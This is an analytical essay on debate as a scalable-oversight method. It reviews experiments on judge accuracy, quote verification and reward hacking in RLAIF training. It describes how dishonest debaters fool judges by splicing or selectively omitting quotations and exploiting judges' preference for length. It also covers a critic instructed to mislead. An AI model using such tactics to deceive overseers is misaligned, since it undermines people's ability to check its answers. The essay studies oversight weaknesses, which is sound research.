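Rebuttal is supposed to narrow an argument to something the judge can check. If it did so in these debates, longer debates should have produced better verdicts. But in the self-play experiments, judges were about as accurate after one turn as after two. Khan and colleagues tried up to six rounds with model judges and got their best accuracy after one or two. GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker judge, became clearly less accurate after the second round. Human judges did no better when they could question the debaters between rounds than when they read a finished transcript.

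Khan and colleagues suspect that the honest debaters chose their quotations badly, so that extra rounds gave the dishonest side more room to argue without giving the judge better evidence. The rules also didn't make the debaters narrow their dispute, so the result is weak evidence about debates with rules that do, like those the OpenAI team used for its physics questions.

Debate helps judges less when no text is hidden from them. Before choosing to hide the stories from judges, Khan and colleagues had GPT-4 debate questions from ten standard benchmarks, with GPT-4 also as the judge. On nine of the ten, the judge did worse than the best result from a single model answering without a debate. Claude 2, a weaker judge, also got no benefit from reading debates between GPT-4 debaters. Kenton and colleagues later compared debate with other methods on a wider range of tasks, using only model judges.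 Debate beat consultancy on all of them. It also beat having the judge answer alone when the judge couldn't see the text, but results were mixed when nothing was hidden.

The table covers the four experiments with human judges. The experimenters never asked a judge whether a particular statement was true.

| Experiment | Debaters | Judges | Verdict accuracy | Records below the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
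| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | Hired writers | 194 crowdworkers, whole story for 90 seconds | No clear gain from arguments | Time taken; survey of judges' strategies |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Hired writers | 16 freelancers, whole story for up to 5 minutes | 72.2% with arguments, 74.8% without | Confidence before and after rebuttals; quality scores for whole arguments |
| Michael and colleagues | People or GPT-4 | 19 participants, excerpts only | People: 84% debate, 74% consultancy. GPT-4: 78% and 80% | Probability after every round; causes of wrong verdicts; ratings of each debater's accuracy |
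| Khan and colleagues | Language models | 21 hired judges, excerpts only | 88% debate, 78% consultancy | Written reason for every verdict; causes of wrong verdicts |

### What the quote tool checks

When the story is hidden, the judge can be certain of only one kind of claim, that a quoted passage appears in the story, because software checks it. In Khan and colleagues' version, a debater marks a passage in its argument as a quotation. The program converts the passage and the story to lower case, removes the punctuation, and searches the story for the passage as an unbroken string. It labels the quotation verified if it finds the string and unverified if it doesn't. It ignores quotations that the debater has not marked, and model judges are instructed to count these as unverified too. Human judges see verified quotes in green and unverified ones in yellow.

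Michael and colleagues' version works similarly. Debaters who reach the limit of 250 highlighted characters per turn can paste in more text from the story, but it isn't highlighted, so the judge has only their word that it is genuine. One judge got tired of this and told a consultant to stop using unhighlighted quotations.

A match shows only that the quoted words appear in the text, not who says them, whether that character is lying, or what comes just before. Suppose that in the ferry story the harbourmaster asks in disbelief, "Ines stole the fares?" With the punctuation removed, a debater could quote this as a statement and the program would verify it. A debater could also leave out the word "not" by starting a quotation just after it.

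Real debaters did something similar. In a debate about the story "The Avenger", the debater defending the wrong answer wanted to show that the character Robert was ruled entirely by logic. He or she joined several short highlighted fragments, left out a few words between them, and added the word "would" to make a sentence. Each fragment was genuine, but the judge could not check the sentence they formed, and decided for the wrong answer.

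Readings are harder to check than joins. Parrish and colleagues give an example about an alien ship that wants to deliver its human passengers unharmed. The argument for the wrong answer accurately quotes the ship saying that its masters will be displeased if the humans arrive damaged. It claims that the masters are probably bounty hunters, since bounty hunters usually want their captives unharmed. The rebuttal is that the story never mentions bounty hunters. The judges in that experiment had five minutes to check the story themselves. A judge who can't see the story can't use a quotation to check the rebuttal, because no passage can show that something is missing from the rest of the story.

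Omission is the hardest problem. Michael and colleagues also ran a consultancy on why Pashkov sold arms to the Cubans. The consultant argued for the wrong answer, that Pashkov wanted them to make trouble for the Americans, and repeatedly cited his real remark about favouring disturbances near the United States. The judge asked for the opening of the story, its ending, and any evidence a defender of the other answer would use. The consultant supplied much of this, and even admitted that the Cubans were later arrested, but in eleven turns never quoted the line in which Pashkov leaves the Cubans' invoice in a stolen car. The judge finally put 60% on the wrong answer and remarked that the consultant might be hiding evidence. In the debate on the same question, an opponent quoted the line in the third round.

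### How much the quotations contribute

Khan and colleagues ran two side experiments on how much judges depend on verified text. The first checked whether model judges pay attention to the labels that mark quotations as verified or unverified. In finished debates on 150 questions, the researchers changed the labels on one debater's quotations from verified to unverified and left the words alone. Under an early set of instructions this made almost no difference, so the judge had been trusting made-up quotations as much as real ones. After the researchers rewrote the instructions, relabelling the dishonest debater's quotations raised accuracy and relabelling the honest debater's lowered it.

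Of all the tests in these papers, this one comes closest to an experiment on one kind of claim. The researchers changed only what the judge could know about the quotation claims, and the verdict changed. This shows that the judge will follow a reliable label when told to, but not that it could tell a real quotation from a false one without the label. The results under the early instructions suggest that it could not.

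In the second side experiment, debaters and consultants could use only quotations, only arguments, or both. GPT-4-Turbo played every role. Accuracy was highest with quotations alone, lower in the usual format that combines the two, and lowest with arguments alone, where the dishonest side could invent anything. Khan and colleagues conclude that letting debaters and consultants use their own words helps the dishonest side more than the honest one. They kept the combined format because it is more natural for human readers and closer to how people use language models.

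In the 2022 experiments, too, human judges did best with extracts and no arguments, though the difference was too small to rely on. In both cases, explaining what the quotations meant did not help judges and may have hurt them. This fits poorly with the theory of debate, in which the argument is supposed to lead the judge to the claims worth checking. If judges do better with quotations alone, these debates may have worked mostly by supplying evidence, which judges then interpreted for themselves.

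But more evidence is not enough by itself. Human consultants gave their judges more new quotation per round than pairs of human debaters did (402 characters against 362), yet their judges were right less often. It also matters that someone with the opposite aim chooses some of the passages. In a debate of quotations alone, each side still picks the lines that favour its answer, but the judge no longer gets either side's account of what the lines mean. A judge with only a few excerpts is least able to verify those accounts.

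Khan and colleagues limit their results to settings where debaters can give the judge verified evidence, and say that without it a dishonest debater could make up another story. For other subjects, they suggest using simulators or experimental data. A simulator would confirm what number a calculation gives, much as the quote tool confirms what words a story contains, but the judge would still have to decide whether that number answers the question.

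### Probabilities after every round

Michael and colleagues' judges gave a probability after each round, so readers can follow a judge's opinion through a debate. In the human debate about Pashkov, the judge's probability for the right answer went from 50% to 30%, then to 60%, and finally to 99%. The judge explained the drop by complaining that the honest debater's evidence had not mentioned arms, but it had included a highlighted quotation about the discovery of "a cache of small arms and ammunition". The honest debater protested, and the judge apologised and changed sides.

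Without the comment, the drop to 30% would look as if the judge had found the other side's case more convincing. A round contains up to 1,500 characters from the two debaters and may include half a dozen claims, but the judge reports one number for all of them. A judge who accepts a false claim and a true one in the same round may report the same number as before.

A debate between two copies of GPT-4 on the same question shows that a correct verdict may owe little to the argument. Both debaters built their cases on the same verified quote, Pashkov's remark about disturbances near the United States. One read it as his motive and the other as part of a plan to create a diversion. The judge started at 60% for the right answer on a hunch, dropped to 50% after the first round, and stayed there for five more. After the seventh round, the judge wrote that the debate was "circular at this point"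 and stopped at 65%. This counts as a correct verdict, but nothing in the transcript suggests that the judge ever learned whose reading of the quote was better, despite asking the debaters to explain this in the first round.

Michael and colleagues measure how much judges learn by taking the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of a judge's final probability for the right answer to the starting one, and averaging this per round. A judge who starts at 50% gains almost one bit by moving to 99% and loses more than five by moving to 1%. Judges gained an average of 0.09 bits per round in human debates and 0.01 or less in the other three conditions. The averages are this low because a few confidently wrong verdicts cancel out many right ones. When judges of human debates were at least 95% sure of their verdicts, they were right 88% of the time. These figures describe how well judges know when to trust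 their verdicts, but a judge could be well calibrated about answers without knowing which of the debaters' statements were true.

The form that participants filled in after each debate came closer to measuring whether judges could verify single claims. Debaters, who had read the story, rated from 1 to 5 how accurately each side had represented the facts and whether the judge had reached the verdict for the right reasons. The second question is very close to asking whether the judge verified the claims behind the verdict. But each rating covers a whole debate and comes from a debater who had just won or lost it.

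### Why coding the mistakes gives no error rate

The most detailed evidence on what goes wrong comes from Michael and colleagues, who went through every human debate and consultancy that ended in a wrong verdict and tagged each with its likely causes, often more than one. Their percentages are consistent with totals of 24 debates and 25 consultancies.

In 33% of the debates that judges got wrong, the judge had stopped too early. 25% ended after one round, including the debate about "The Avenger", and in the other 8% the judge switched sides and stopped before anyone could respond to the new reasoning. In 46% of the wrong debates, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence from the story. In 38% the judge had missed a clear argument by the honest debater, and in 29% the dishonest debater had appealed to a false intuition. In the consultancies, the most common cause of error, at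 52%, was that the judge failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant.

Michael and colleagues find this encouraging because a more skilled honest debater would overlook less evidence and a rule against stopping early would be easy to add, whereas a more skilled consultant would hide evidence better. Khan and colleagues tagged 161 wrong human verdicts in the same way and found a similar pattern. The honest debater had chosen quotations badly in 67% of the debates that were judged wrongly, and the judge had failed to extract key evidence in 74% of the consultancies that were judged wrongly. They blamed an invalid leap of logic by the judge in only 2% of these debates, though they found the judge inattentive in 25%.

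These figures may not show that judges handle claims well when they see the right evidence, partly because the researchers did the tagging with the story and the right answer in front of them. They had picked questions on which careful readers of the whole story agreed, so the story usually contains good support for the right answer. Someone who knows where that support is can often name a better quotation than the one the debater used. The tag can then apply even if the judge should have been able to decide correctly from what the debate contained.

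The larger problem is that Michael and colleagues tagged only debates that ended in wrong verdicts, about 24 of them, and left out the 130 or so that ended correctly. Calculating an error rate for a kind of claim requires knowing how often judges faced it as well as how often they got it wrong. Judges also made mistakes about claims in the debates that ended correctly. For example, the judge who overlooked the cache of small arms had missed a clear argument by the honest debater, which is a mistake one of the tags describes. Nobody tagged it, because the honest debater noticed and the judge reached the right verdict.

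Suppose judges missed a clear argument in one in five of the debates that ended correctly. That would be 26 debates, compared with about nine that ended incorrectly, so roughly three-quarters of the debates with this lapse would have ended in the right verdict. The published table would look the same if judges never missed a clear argument in the debates they got right. The tags also apply to whole debates, so a judge who accepted four false claims can get the same tag as a judge who accepted one. Most tags don't distinguish between accepting something false and rejecting something true, so we can't calculate either error rate from them.

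Khan and colleagues repeated some judgments, which hints at whether mistakes are random or systematic. When GPT-4-Turbo judged the same debate several times, taking the majority verdict raised accuracy by four points. That removed about a fifth of the errors, and using more than three votes removed no more, so the rest look systematic. Pooling human judges' verdicts raised accuracy more, from 88% to between 95% and 98%. But each person had read a separately generated debate on the same question, so pooling also evened out the debaters' good and bad performances. Khan and colleagues leave open how much of the improvement came from the judges and how much from the debaters.

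## Why the accuracy of verdicts does not reveal the accuracy of claim judgments

Judges picked the right answer in 84% of Michael and colleagues' human debates, but that figure doesn't show how often they could tell whether a debater's claim was true. A verdict depends on what the judge believed beforehand, which evidence the debaters bring out, how well the judge assesses each claim, how the judge combines those assessments, and cues unrelated to any claim. A judge can therefore reach the right verdict without checking any claims. The experiments mostly observe only the verdict, and many combinations of these factors produce the same share of right verdicts.

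This would matter much less in the 2018 game, where the verdict depends on one leaf claim, so verdict accuracy would come close to measuring how well judges decide leaf claims. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their version is looser, since their judges rule on a whole transcript instead of one component of the argument.

### What goes into a verdict

Carro and colleagues measured prior belief directly, by asking judges which of two statements they believed before and after reading a debate. GPT-5.2 was right about 85% of the time before and 90% after, so the second figure alone could make the debate seem far more helpful than it was. Claude Sonnet 4 was still right 79% of the time after reading debates that, if anything, lowered its accuracy from 85% (the drop was not quite statistically significant). Human judges were right only 57.6% of the time afterward, but they had started at 41.3%.

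Prior belief explains much less in the experiments with hidden stories. Michael and colleagues' judges began with a probability between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates. This strength of the design removes one of the five ingredients almost entirely, but the other four remain.

The judge also can't weigh a passage that nobody quotes. In the debate about Pashkov, an opponent quoted the line about the Cubans' invoice, but in the consultancy on the same question, the consultant left it out. A judge who assessed claims equally well in both could reach the right verdict in the debate and the wrong one in the consultancy.

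Judges who agree about every claim can still disagree about the verdict. In the ferry story, two judges might both accept that Ines was protecting her brother and that she had stolen money herself, but one might decide for Alice and the other for Bob because they disagree about which motive better explains the burnt ledger. Mistakes can also cancel out, so a judge who wrongly believes one claim from each side may reach the same verdict as a judge who believes neither.

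The best evidence about irrelevant cues comes from an experiment with detective stories. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had language models argue over which of two suspects was guilty to human judges who had not read the story. They then rewrote one side's arguments to add jargon or logical fallacies, make them longer, or rely on information the judge had seen early on. They did this as often for the side accusing an innocent suspect as for the side accusing the culprit. Across 369 judges, the rewriting moved verdicts an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side.

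The effect may be smaller in ordinary debates, because Liu and colleagues kept a rewritten debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges towards the rewritten side and none away from it. The longer versions also contained an extra supporting reason, so presentation may not account for the whole shift. Speaking order seemed to matter even more. Judges were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when that debater spoke second. But each of the four stories had a fixed speaking order, so differences between the stories may explain some of this gap.

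Even a model with fewer ingredients has too many unknowns for one figure to settle. Let e be the share of debates in which decisive evidence comes out. Let a be the share of those debates that the judge gets right, and g the share that the judge gets right when no decisive evidence comes out. Then

verdict accuracy = e × a + (1 − e) × g

An accuracy of 84% fits e = 0.68, a = 1 and g = 0.5. It also fits e = 0.8, a = 0.9 and g = 0.6, or e = 0.5, a = 0.9 and g = 0.78.

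We could learn something from verdict accuracy if we knew one of the unknowns. If we knew that judges only guessed when decisive evidence was missing, g would be 0.5, and a would have to be at least 84% whatever the value of e, which would be a useful minimum for how well judges use decisive evidence. But a describes whole verdicts, so it depends on how the judge combines the claims and on any cues, as well as on how the judge assesses each claim.

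In an experiment by Elasky and colleagues, a judge's method changed when a critic was added to the transcript, but its score barely changed. The judge, a small language model called gpt-oss-20B, had to say whether a larger model's solutions to programming problems were correct. The researchers reviewed a sample of its correct verdicts to see whether it had worked through the problem itself. It had done so in 67% to 82% of them without a critic, depending on the format, but in only 16% to 31% with one. Its overall score at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones rose by 1.4 points with a critic, which could easily be chance, so nobody could have learned from the score that the judge had largely stopped checking the solutions itself.

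### Three judges who score 84%

A single accuracy score can hide a lot about how a judge performs, as three hypothetical judges illustrate. Each reads debates between two answers and picks the right one about 84% of the time.

Judge A never makes a mistake about a claim when the relevant evidence is available. Decisive evidence comes out in 68% of debates, and A gets all of those right. In the other 32%, A tosses a coin and is right half the time:

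0.68 + 0.32 × 0.5 = 0.84

Judge B is mediocre at assessing claims and is right about each one 70% of the time. Every debate contains five independent claims that bear on the answer, and B picks the answer that most of them seem to favour. The verdict is right whenever B is right about at least three of the five, which happens 83.7% of the time.

Judge C picks the answer of the debater who shows a certain sign, such as quoting more, and doesn't assess claims at all. The honest debater happens to show this sign in 84% of debates.

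The three judges' results diverge when the argument or the debaters change. Suppose a judge must rule on a single argument with five steps, all of which must hold. B judges all five steps correctly only 17% of the time (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.168), so B accepts a sound argument only 17% of the time. If exactly one step is false, B accepts the argument only by being wrong about that step and right about the other four. This happens 7% of the time, so B rejects the argument 93% of the time. If half the arguments are sound and half have one false step, B is right about 55% of the time, barely better than chance.

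Once dishonest debaters learn to quote as much as honest ones, C's accuracy falls to 50%, because the amount of quoting no longer indicates who is honest. A and B don't use that sign, so they are unaffected.

| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on a single claim | 100% if the evidence is available | 70% | Doesn't assess claims |
| Verdict accuracy in the original debates | 84% | 84% | 84% |
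| All five steps must hold | 84% | 55% | 84% |
| Dishonest debaters imitate the sign | 84% | 84% | 50% |
| Decisive evidence comes out in 90% of debates | 95% | 84% | 84% |

The third row assumes that decisive evidence about all five steps comes out as often as before, and that the sign is as reliable for five-step arguments as it was for the original debates. The last row assumes that B's accuracy on each claim stays at 70% and that the sign does not become more reliable.

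Real judges probably mix these methods, and the published records don't show in what proportions. Khan and colleagues blamed most wrong verdicts in debates on the honest side's poor choice of quotations, as one would expect if their judges resembled A. But 13 of the 16 judges who answered their survey said they relied mostly on quotes, and stronger debaters quoted more. A judge who relies on quotes may read them carefully, like A, or just notice who has more, like C.

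The explanations from Liu and colleagues' judges are similarly ambiguous. Judges who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who focused on other things, such as motive. Some may have tested a claim about a physical clue, while others may have just preferred the side that talked about physical clues, and that side may usually have been right in these stories.

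Khan and colleagues ruled out some signs. Their model judges favoured longer arguments and sometimes gave verdicts that depended on which answer came first, so the researchers limited the length of arguments and ran each debate before the model judge in both orders. Their human judges showed little preference for either position when they had a debate to read. These checks make it less likely that C's method explains the results, but they cover only the signs the researchers thought to look for.

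### Why a low score doesn't show that claims were uncheckable

The same reasoning applies to low scores. If decisive evidence appeared in only 20% of debates, Judge A would score 60% without misjudging a claim. An experimenter who saw only the 60% might conclude that the claims were too hard for the judge, when the actual cause was that the debaters rarely presented decisive evidence.

In 26% of the debates that Khan and colleagues' judges got wrong, the researchers thought the right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations. In 14%, the right answer required large inferences or guesses that went beyond the text. In these debates, a judge could have assessed every quoted passage correctly and still lacked a good reason to choose the right answer.

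Judges can also fail to check claims that they are able to check. Without a critic, Elasky and colleagues' small judge worked through most of the problems it got right, so it was evidently able to do that work. With a critic, it mostly summarised the critic's opinion as testimony. If its score had dropped, the cause might have been how it used the critic rather than how difficult the claims were.

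The two experiments by Parrish and colleagues, in which arguments gave no clear benefit, show even less about verifiability. The judges could consult the story themselves, and they may have checked some of the debaters' claims successfully without learning anything they couldn't have learned from the extracts.

### Choosing between two answers

In most of these experiments, the judge chooses between two answers, one of which is right. The judge can pick the side that looks better without deciding whether any particular claim is true.

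Imagine that Alice and Bob each quote a line to explain why Ines burnt the ledger. The judge thinks there is a 40% chance that Alice's line means what she says it means, and a 25% chance that Bob's does, so the judge doubts both readings. But the judge has to divide 100% between the two answers, and might put about 62% on Alice's. If Alice's answer is right, the verdict counts as correct, even though the judge thought the main claim supporting it was probably false.

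Comparing two debaters also hides a judge's gullibility if the judge is gullible about both. For example, a judge might accept 90% of true claims and 60% of false ones. The honest debater makes five true claims, and the dishonest debater makes five false ones. The judge picks the side with more claims that seem true and tosses a coin if they tie. If the judgments are independent, this judge reaches the right verdict about 86% of the time, despite believing most of the false claims. Real dishonest debaters mix true claims with false ones, which would make the judge's task harder, but verdict accuracy between 80% and 90% is compatible with a very high false-acceptance rate.

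A judge may also choose an answer by elimination. If the judge catches Bob misquoting a passage, the judge can pick Alice's answer without checking any of her claims. The judge has verified that one of Bob's claims is false, but the verdict does not show how well the judge can assess Alice's claims.

It is still reasonable to ask a judge to compare claims. Comparison works even for claims with no definite truth value, and people may find it easier than judging each claim on its own, just as it is easier to say which of two bags is heavier than to say what each one weighs. But it is a mistake to treat success at comparison as evidence of success at judging single claims.

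Comparison may also be easier to exploit. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* includes a preliminary experiment without debate in which a weaker model saw two solutions to the same mathematics problem and chose the one it considered better. The model in training learned to exploit this judge faster than when the judge ruled on one solution at a time, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. The researchers had hoped that seeing a correct solution next to an incorrect one would make the judge harder to fool. A debate might have gone better, since a critic could have objected, but the result shows that putting two answers side by side doesn't by itself make a judge check either of them.

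### The verdict is what training uses

A defender of the standard experiments can reply that debate is meant to produce a training signal, and that signal is the verdict. Kenton and colleagues justify measuring verdict accuracy on these grounds, as a proxy for how useful debate would be in training. If judges reward the right answers, it may not matter how accurately they judge individual claims.

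*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* makes this reply stronger than it was in 2024. In its experiments, one model solves mathematics problems, a critic attacks the solution, and a weaker model judges whether the final answer is correct. The solver's reward is the share of eight sampled verdicts that go in its favour. The solver's accuracy on problems it had not trained on peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when an automatic answer checker replaced the judge. As training went on, accuracy stayed near its peak with the critic but declined without one.

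One variation supports the reply especially well. The researchers weakened the judge, told the solver to give wrong answers, and told the critic to mislead. The critic invented arithmetic errors, and the judge often accepted them as real. The solver still learned to ignore its instructions, and its accuracy improved about as much as it did with a critic given ordinary instructions. A judge can therefore accept many false claims and still provide a useful reward, because the reward only has to be higher, on average, for correct answers than for incorrect ones.

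This shows that training can work without high claim-level accuracy, at least on mathematics problems with definite answers. Verdict accuracy measured before training may still fail to predict what happens during it. Training reinforces whatever wins, so it is the process most likely to discover the sign that Judge C follows. When the critic had no word limit, it wrote longer and longer objections and soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Judges A and B would not have been vulnerable to this.

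The researchers noticed the problem because they knew the answers to the mathematics problems. Debate is meant for questions whose answers nobody knows, so developers could not measure verdict accuracy on those questions directly and would have to rely on figures from other questions. Whether those figures still apply depends on how the judges reached their verdicts, because a change that does not affect Judge A's accuracy can severely reduce Judge B's or Judge C's.

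When training rewards the final answer, finding a real flaw in the solver's reasoning doesn't settle the judge's verdict, because the answer might still be right. The judge then has to work out the correct answer independently, which is much harder than confirming one flaw. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* acknowledges that this gives up some of debate's theoretical advantage, which is that the judge only has to check a small claim. Training may also reward right answers reached through bad reasoning, which matters to anyone who plans to rely on the reasoning.

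### Why more persuasive debaters produce better verdicts

A different defence starts from Khan and colleagues' finding that verdicts became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive. The researchers never used the right answers to choose arguments, so if winning had nothing to do with truth, more persuasive debaters should not have made verdicts more accurate. The finding held for three model judges. It did not hold when consultants became more persuasive, so better writing alone can't explain the improvement. Kenton and colleagues later found a weaker version of the same trend on a wider range of tasks.

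This is good evidence that truth had an advantage in those debates, whatever gave it that advantage. It also limits what Judge C could be like. A sign equally available to both sides would not produce the trend, so the sign Judge C relies on would have to favour the honest side more strongly as the debaters improved.

But all three imaginary judges could produce the trend without getting any better at assessing claims. If stronger debaters bring out decisive evidence in 68% of debates instead of 50%, Judge A's accuracy rises from 75% to 84%. If they give Judge B five independent claims instead of three, B's accuracy rises from 78% to 84%, though B still misjudges three claims in ten. And if more passages in the story support the right answer than the wrong one, stronger debaters may widen the honest side's lead in quotations by searching the story more thoroughly, which would help Judge C.

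The trend also covers a limited range of debaters. Khan and colleagues' strongest debater was no more persuasive when it chose from 32 arguments at each turn instead of 16. None of the debaters in the tournament had been trained to win debates. Their earlier training as assistants encouraged honesty, and they sometimes conceded when defending the wrong answer. Khan and colleagues tried to reduce this by changing the instructions and using more plausible wrong answers, but some of the honest side's advantage may still have come from debaters being bad at lying. Khan and colleagues say it is unclear whether the method would work with deceptive models.

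Debaters' ratings from model judges also only partly predict how accurate human judges will be. In a separate experiment, human judges read debates by two weaker debaters. Their verdicts were less accurate than with the strongest debater, as the trend would predict, but about equally accurate with both weaker debaters. Yet the weaker debaters' ratings were 139 points apart, a larger gap than the one between the better of the two and the strongest debater. People and models may find different things persuasive. If so, training a debater to persuade a model judge might improve its effect on people less than the ratings suggest.

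Truth and persuasion went together in the story debates, where the researchers limited length and verified quotations. The clearest counterexample to a general link between the two is the trained critic that could write as much as it liked. It won more often by writing at length, which exploited a weakness in the judge.

### Is hidden text a fair stand-in for missing expertise?

Hiding the story makes sense because an AI system may know things that its supervisor doesn't, and the supervisor may have time to see only a small part of what the system has seen. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* gives the example of an AI system that drafts a legal contract several thousand pages long. Even expert lawyers would take a very long time to check all of it, but if a second system points out a few lines as faulty, a person can quickly judge whether they are.

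This is close to the position of a judge in a story debate, and the experiments provide direct evidence that an opponent helps with this kind of supervision.

Hiding information from the judge is a much less convincing stand-in for the case where a supervisor could read everything and still not follow it. It also leaves out the gap in persuasiveness that *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* predicts between future systems and their judges. Kenton and colleagues' mixed results on tasks with nothing hidden are a reason to doubt that debate's advantage extends to such supervisors. But those results are limited too, because the judges were less capable language models, which may be worse at following an argument than the people they stand in for.

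Good results on short debates also can't tell us how far accuracy would fall on long ones. A question about a story of some 8,000 tokens may depend on one or two passages, while a scientific question may depend on findings from many papers. If an answer needed three independent pieces of decisive evidence, and each came out 68% of the time, Judge A would have all three in only 31% of debates and would score 66%. Judge B does badly whenever every step has to hold. Only Judge C's accuracy wouldn't necessarily fall as arguments get longer, but a stronger dishonest debater could defeat C more completely than the other judges.

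Khan and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments also depend on having something to quote. They add that a model may have knowledge from its training that is hard to cite and hard to verify with any particular tool.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes an even harder case, in which a system acts on statistical patterns in a large dataset, and the patterns can't be described briefly in words. Suppose a model predicts that a compound is toxic because of a faint pattern across a million measurements. An honest debater could report the prediction, and software could confirm that the measurements exist, but no excerpt from them would let a judge see the pattern.

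## Experiments that had claims judged one at a time

*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), by Saunders, Rachbach and colleagues at the research organisation Ought, describes an experiment that tested how well people judge single claims by showing them individual claims from short arguments about film reviews. Among experiments with people, it is still the closest test of what the theory of debate requires of a judge.

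### Claim trees about film reviews

Each trial began with a randomly chosen review by the film critic Roger Ebert. An expert who worked for Ought read the whole review and wrote a root claim about it, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert had to be at least 90% sure that the claim was true or at least 90% sure that it was false. The expert then built a case for the root claim, even if it was false, using subclaims and quotations from the review that supported each subclaim. A second expert, who had also read the review, added quotations to rebut each step, for example by showing that a supporting quotation was out of context.

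Each judge saw only one step of the tree, without the review, and gave a probability between 0% and 100%. Judges at the bottom of a tree saw one subclaim with the quotations for and against it, and estimated how likely the subclaim was to be true. Judges at the top saw the root claim, the subclaims and the rebuttals, and estimated how likely the root claim was to be true if all the subclaims were true. In the ferry story's terms, judges at the bottom assessed reading claims and judges at the top assessed a sufficiency claim.

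Ought made three versions of every tree. At depth 0, judges saw only the root claim. At depth 1, they saw the root claim with quotations for and against it. Depth 2 added the subclaims, so a tree had about four steps to judge instead of one. The analysis covers 49 trees, 24 with true root claims and 25 with false ones. Judges made 2,722 judgments, including 1,552 on the 207 steps of the depth-2 trees.

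Ought decided whether to accept a root claim with a weakest-link rule, which accepts the claim only if every step in its tree passes. This rule makes it hard for a false claim to pass, which was Ought's priority, but it also rejects many true ones. If a tree has four sound steps and each independently passes 80% of the time, the whole tree passes only 41% of the time. Results for whole trees can therefore look much worse than the judges' performance on single steps.

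### How much the scores depend on the settings

Judges who saw only the root claim did no better than chance. They assigned a median probability of 50% to both true and false claims, and when they had to guess, they judged 20 of 51 claims correctly. Prior belief therefore doesn't explain the results at greater depth.

Ought's best result at depth 2 was an accuracy of 0.69, with a precision of 0.91 (10 of the 11 accepted claims were true) and a recall of 0.42 (the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims). The false-acceptance rate was therefore 4% and the false-rejection rate 58%. Both rates are for whole trees, not for the single claims that the judges saw.

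Ought also chose the settings behind this result after seeing the data. At least four people judged each step, and Ought combined their probabilities by taking a chosen percentile and passing the step if that value was above a chosen threshold. The best settings were the 1st percentile and 23%, so a step failed, roughly, if any judge gave it a probability below 23%. Ought reports three other settings, and the table's counts for these are calculated from the precision and recall it gives.

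| A step passes if | True claims accepted, of 24 | False claims accepted, of 25 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st percentile is above 23% (best fit) | 10 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 1st percentile is above 29% | 9 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 25th percentile is above 50% | 12 | 8 | 0.59 |
| Median is above 75% | 6 | 4 | 0.55 |

An accuracy of 0.59 means 29 right decisions out of 49, and coin tosses would do at least that well about one time in eight. The high precision in the first row is also weaker evidence than it looks. Ought fitted the settings for depth 0 in the same way and got a precision of 1.0, although those judges had seen no evidence. That precision came from only two accepted claims, both of which happened to be true.

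Relying on the most sceptical judge is also a problem because Ought did not keep the number of judges per step constant. The more people judge a step, the more likely one of them is to give it a very low probability.

The experiment also can't show whether breaking a claim down made it easier to judge. With fitted settings, accuracy was 0.65 at depth 1 and 0.69 at depth 2, a difference too small to mean much with so few trees. Judges at the top of a depth-2 tree could also read up to 600 characters of evidence, while judges at depth 1 could read only 400. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that breaking a task down is useful only if people can judge the parts more easily than the whole, and that it is an open question how far this holds for AI alignment research.

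### Disagreement about single steps

The settings mattered so much because people who saw the same step often disagreed widely about it. On average they gave true claims higher probabilities than false ones, but the average for most steps was above 50%, even when the expert had written the claim to be false. Some true claims convinced everyone, but no false claim seemed clearly false to everyone. If Ought had averaged the probabilities for each step, it would have accepted more false claims.

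This lean is the most useful finding about single claims, but Ought presents it as a graph and gives no error rates for steps. Anyone could calculate them from the judgments Ought published, but they would be hard to interpret. The expert estimated the probability that a claim was true of the review, while the judge estimated how likely it was given a few quotations. If the quotations are misleading, a judge can be right to think a false claim is likely.

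Careful training doesn't remove this kind of disagreement, which Ought suspected came from unclear instructions. In *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues, 2024), five people labelled each step of language models' answers to questions that required several steps of reasoning. They decided whether a Wikipedia paragraph supported each factual step and whether each logical step followed from the earlier ones, assuming the facts were right. After three pilot rounds to select and train the labellers, agreement was still only 0.49 on factual steps and 0.46 on logical ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. In 18% of the answers, at least one step had no label that three of the five people agreed on. On factual steps, people often disagreed about how much general knowledge they could add to what the paragraph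 said.

Jacovi and colleagues' tests of language models give some support for judging steps separately. The models, which dated from 2023 or earlier, leaned towards "correct" when they judged whether a step followed logically, much as Ought's judges leaned towards belief. But they distinguished sound answers from faulty ones better when they judged each step and rejected any answer with a bad step than when they judged the whole answer at once. Google's PaLM 2 scored 76.4 out of 100 when judging steps separately and 61.9 when judging whole answers. Most of the improvement came from catching faulty answers, which made up 80% of the test. The models remained poor at recognising fully correct answers, so here too the weakest-link rule worked better for rejecting bad arguments than for accepting good ones.

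Adding judges helps less if they tend to make the same mistakes. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), 475 people checked 1,918 single sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models and could research each sentence online. Individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time, and majority votes, with an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, were right 80.6% of the time. If people's mistakes had been independent, a majority of five would have been right about 90% of the time. Many people therefore made mistakes on the same sentences, and a debater could exploit such systematic errors.

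Jain and colleagues also built an AI rater that searched the web. It was right 87.7% of the time overall. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the human majority was right 71.3% of the time. Showing people the evidence the AI rater had found helped them on these sentences, but when they also saw its verdict and confidence, they relied on the rater too much. Khan and colleagues found a similar result with model judges, which did better with quotations alone than with quotations and the debaters' explanations of them.

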